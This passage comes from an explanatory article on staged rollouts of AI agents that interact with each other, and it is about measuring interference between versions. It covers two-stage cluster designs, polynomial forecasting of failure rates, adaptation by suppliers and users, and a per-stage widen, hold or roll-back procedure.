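The new version does far worse when it is common, as you can see by reading down the columns, and it slightly harms customers who never received it. A random canary at a single share can't show either effect, because all its participants are in the same situation.

*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that used this design with people. The researchers randomly assigned each village a dosage, then chose households within it to receive the programme. They assumed that people could influence neighbours in their own village but not people in other villages. This assumption is less plausible for bakeries, because a large wholesaler may sell to every cluster.

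Baird and colleagues show that varying the share makes the estimate of the new version's average effect less precise. Their best design for learning how results change with the share uses two groups of clusters, with shares equally far above and below 50%. The shares should be at least 71 percentage points apart, for example about 15% and 85%, and further apart when results within a cluster are more alike. The design is statistically sound, but an 85% share is a risky first step with an agent that can settle invoices. A vendor should probably use so high a share only in a few small clusters, after the staff trial.

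| Design | What new copies mostly meet | Best use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random users at a low share | Old copies | Finding faults between versions | Few encounters between two new copies |
| Whole clusters | New copies | Estimating results at full rollout | Less precision, and few mixed encounters |
| Two-stage | Old copies in some clusters, new ones in others | Learning how results change with the share | A less precise average effect, and some early high-share clusters |

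### Forecasting full rollout from early stages

Most vendors will widen a rollout in steps anyway, and the results at each step contain some information about the next, but forecasting from them requires assumptions. *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?* (2025) explains the difficulty by counting the ways to assign a treatment. With 20 tenants and three stages, there are $2^{60}$ possible assignments, or about a billion billion, if tenants can switch back and forth between the old and new models, and the team sees the results of only one. If every assignment could have an unrelated result, the one the team sees couldn't be used to predict the results of full rollout.

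*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) makes this manageable by assuming that participants affect each other only in small groups. If each result depends on combinations of at most $\beta$ participants' versions, and the vendor chooses who gets the new version at random, the expected average result is a polynomial of degree $\beta$ in the rollout share. Fitting that polynomial takes $\beta + 1$ measurements, one of which can come from before the rollout. The team needs only the average result at each stage and doesn't have to know who deals with whom.

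Encounters between two agents fit this well. The result depends on two versions, so $\beta$ is 2 and the formula for $F(p)$ at the start of this section is a quadratic. If a haulier's agent changes how the mill's agent treats the bakery, the result depends on three versions and the team needs a cubic.

Suppose the vendor of the waiting agents records only the fleet-wide failure rate, which is 2.0% at a 5% share and 2.3% at 20%. The rate has risen by 0.3 points over 15 points of share. A straight line through the two measurements gives

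$$2.3 + \frac{0.3}{15} \times 80 = 3.9\%$$

at full rollout. The vendor then goes to 50% and measures 3.5%, where the line predicted 2.9%. A quadratic through all three measurements gives 7.3%. The forecast has nearly doubled, although nothing about the new version has changed.

The forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights that depend only on the shares $p_t$:

$$\hat F(1) = \sum_t \ell_t\, \hat F(p_t), \qquad \ell_t = \prod_{s \neq t} \frac{1 - p_s}{p_t - p_s}$$

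For shares of 5%, 20% and 50%, the weights are about 5.9, −10.6 and 5.6, so an error of 0.1 points in the middle measurement moves the forecast by more than one point. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 points takes roughly 20,000 to 34,000 independent encounters per measurement. If all three measurements have that standard error, the 95% interval for full rollout is 4.7% to 9.9%.

The vendor could fit the quadratic sooner by using the failure rate before the rollout as its third measurement, but the forecast would be too imprecise to use. With failure rates of 1.94% at a share of zero, 2.0% at 5% and 2.3% at 20%, the forecast is about 7%. If the first rate had been measured as 1.90%, the three points would lie on a straight line and the forecast would be 3.9% again. With the same standard error of 0.1 points on each measurement, the forecast would have a standard error of about 13 points.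 Early stages can show that the new version is failing now, but they are a poor basis for forecasting the failure rate at full rollout.

Cortez and colleagues' theory supports the same point. Their estimator is unbiased if the assumptions hold, and it remained unbiased in simulations on artificial networks, where simple comparisons of treated and untreated people were far off. But the bound on its variance grows in proportion to $(\beta/p)^{2\beta}$, where $p$ is now the share at the last stage. With $\beta = 2$, stopping at 5% instead of 50% makes this factor 10,000 times larger.

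When the right degree is unknown, they recommend erring on the low side, which keeps the forecast stable but would have produced the wrong 3.9% in the example. *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie, 2023) suggests using the rollout stages to choose between statistical models, by checking how well each one explains results from a stage that wasn't used to fit it. The straight line fails this check at the 50% stage, when half of the fleet already has the new version.

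A vendor that logs both agents' versions can forecast much better. Suppose its agents have 100,000 encounters with each other in a month. At a 5% share, about 250 are between two new copies, and 18 of those fail. If the encounters are independent, the 95% interval for that failure rate is 4.6% to 11.1%. So after the first stage, the vendor knows that the failure rate at full rollout will probably be much higher than the 2.0% it sees now. At a 20% share, there are about 4,000 such encounters, and the interval shrinks to roughly 6.5% to 8.1%, which is narrower than the quadratic forecast's interval after the 50% stage.

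This works because the vendor observes the type of encounter that will become common instead of inferring it from an average. Forecasts from averages are still useful when the effect passes through a third party, such as a supplier that serves both new and old copies and slows down with all of them.

### Rolling out further in part of the fleet

Another way to shorten the extrapolation is to upgrade a large share of one part of the fleet and leave the rest alone. Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2025) studied this option in *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference*. If the vendor is willing to upgrade 10% of its fleet, it could pick a fifth of its tenants and upgrade half of those in steps. Within that group, the vendor extrapolates the polynomial from a 50% share instead of 10%. It then multiplies the estimated effect by five, because only a fifth of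 the fleet could receive the new version.

This estimate has less variance, but it has some bias because some of the chosen tenants' counterparts are outside the group and never get the new version. If the new version can only make failures more common, the estimate will be too low. Choosing whole clusters of connected tenants reduces the bias, because fewer links cross the group's boundary.

Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the design on a real network of Amazon products that people buy together, using simulated outcomes, a budget of 10% and $\beta = 3$. The table shows the lowest mean squared error for each way of choosing the group.

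| Design | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rollout across the whole network | 38 |
| Part of the network, chosen at random | 0.32 |
| Clusters based on product features | 0.22 |
| Clusters based on the actual links | 0.024 |

Concentrating the rollout brings most of the improvement, even if the vendor doesn't know the network. The figures slightly overstate what a vendor would gain, because the researchers tried many shares within the group and picked the best, while a vendor would have to choose one beforehand. If similar customers deal with each other, though, clusters with few outside links will differ from one another, so a few of them may not represent the fleet.

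When only pairs mattered ($\beta = 2$), the random version of the design did about as well as an ordinary rollout, but slightly worse at small budgets. So a vendor whose agents settle invoices one to one would gain little from concentrating the rollout unless it also used clusters. Concentrating the rollout could help more when agents pass work along a chain.

### Adaptation

So far we have assumed that the new version behaves the same way with a given counterpart as its share of the rollout changes. But people and rival agents learn its habits and adapt. A bookkeeper who finds that the new version always accepts the third offer will stop making good first ones. Adaptation can also help the new version. For example, a supplier may correct a delivery form that it keeps misreading.

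The larger the share of interactions a new agent handles, the more others gain by studying it. In a hypothetical case, a large supplier has 200 disputes a month with the vendor's customers. For €2,000, it could reprogram its billing agent to gain €40 in each dispute handled by the vendor's new model. That would bring in €400 a month at a 5% share and €8,000 at full rollout. If the supplier wants its money back within a month, it will act only once the share passes 25%.

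A vendor that paused at 20% to forecast would see no sign of this. Cortez and colleagues note that their assumption generally rules out thresholds, because whether a threshold has been crossed depends on many participants at once. A small canary is therefore likely to overstate how well an exploitable agent will perform. The vendor can partly compensate by paying testers to exploit the new version before the rollout, offering them the same rewards a supplier would get.

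Adaptation also takes time, and in a staged rollout the new version's share grows as time passes. To separate the two effects, the vendor can hold the share steady for a few weeks and see whether the failure rate keeps changing. It can also compare tenants who got the new version eight weeks ago with tenants who got it this week, if it chose both groups at random. If the earlier group does worse in the same cells, its regular counterparts have probably learned something, or its clerks have stopped checking the agent's work. If failures rise in both groups, the increase could come from, for example, month-end invoices, suppliers that adapted to every new copy, or more encounters between new copies.

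Users adapt too, by giving the agent new tasks, as Codex users did when they moved to longer tasks. If clerks come to trust the new invoice agent and hand over disputes they used to settle themselves, disputes might grow from 35% to 45% of its encounters. At the failure rates in the invoice example, the overall failure rate would rise from 3.45% to about 4.0%, even if the agent did no worse at any task.

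### A procedure for each stage

Before the first stage, the vendor should write down its stages, its limits and how long each stage will last. A stage should be long enough to include a month end and some repeated dealings with the same suppliers. At the end of each one, the team does the following:

1. It measures the mix again, with the counterpart's version as part of the cell wherever both agents belong to the fleet.
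2. It recalculates the weighted failure rate and its bounds for the current stage, the next stage and full rollout. Each has its own target mix, because the proportions of new and old counterparts differ.
3. It checks the important cells one at a time, including encounters between two new copies and between a new and an old one.
4. It widens, holds or rolls back by the rules it wrote beforehand.

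| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The upper bounds for the next stage and for full rollout are within the limit, and every important cell passes | Widen |
| A bound crosses the limit, or an important cell has too few encounters | Hold, then repair the new version or collect the missing encounters |
| The failure rate at the current stage, or in any one cell, is clearly above its stop limit | Roll back |

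Suppose the vendor of the waiting agents sets a 3% limit on the failure rate for encounters within the fleet. If the vendor checked only the current failure rate, it would widen the rollout after the 5% stage (2.0%) and again after the 20% stage (2.3%), then discover the problem at 50%. Under the rules in the table, the vendor stops widening the rollout after the first stage, because encounters between two new copies fail at least 4.6% of the time. A repaired version counts as a new version, so it starts again at 5%.

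Checking several times makes false alarms more likely. If each of four stages has a 5% chance of stopping a harmless version, the chance that at least one stops it is about 19%. Lowering the chance to 1.25% at each stage keeps the total to about 5%. For failures that could seriously hurt a customer, the extra false alarms are probably worth accepting.

Holding isn't always the cautious choice. In the example of the misread dates, a vendor that pauses at 50% keeps the fleet close to its worst point. The vendor should go back to a low share, or finish quickly if the staff trial and the upgraded clusters show that new copies work well together. A vendor can avoid the choice by making the new version write dates that old copies can read.

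It also helps to keep a few whole clusters on the old version until the end of the rollout. Once the new version reaches a 95% share, old copies scattered through the fleet no longer represent conditions before the rollout, because nearly all their encounters within the fleet are with new copies. The clusters kept on the old version show what the failure rate would have been without the new one, as long as they rarely interact with the rest of the fleet.

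Rolling back the software does not undo changes in how suppliers and clerks deal with the agent. Suppliers keep what they have learned, and clerks may go on handing over disputes that the old version handles badly. The failure rate may therefore not return to its old level, so the team should measure the mix of counterparts and tasks again after a rollback.
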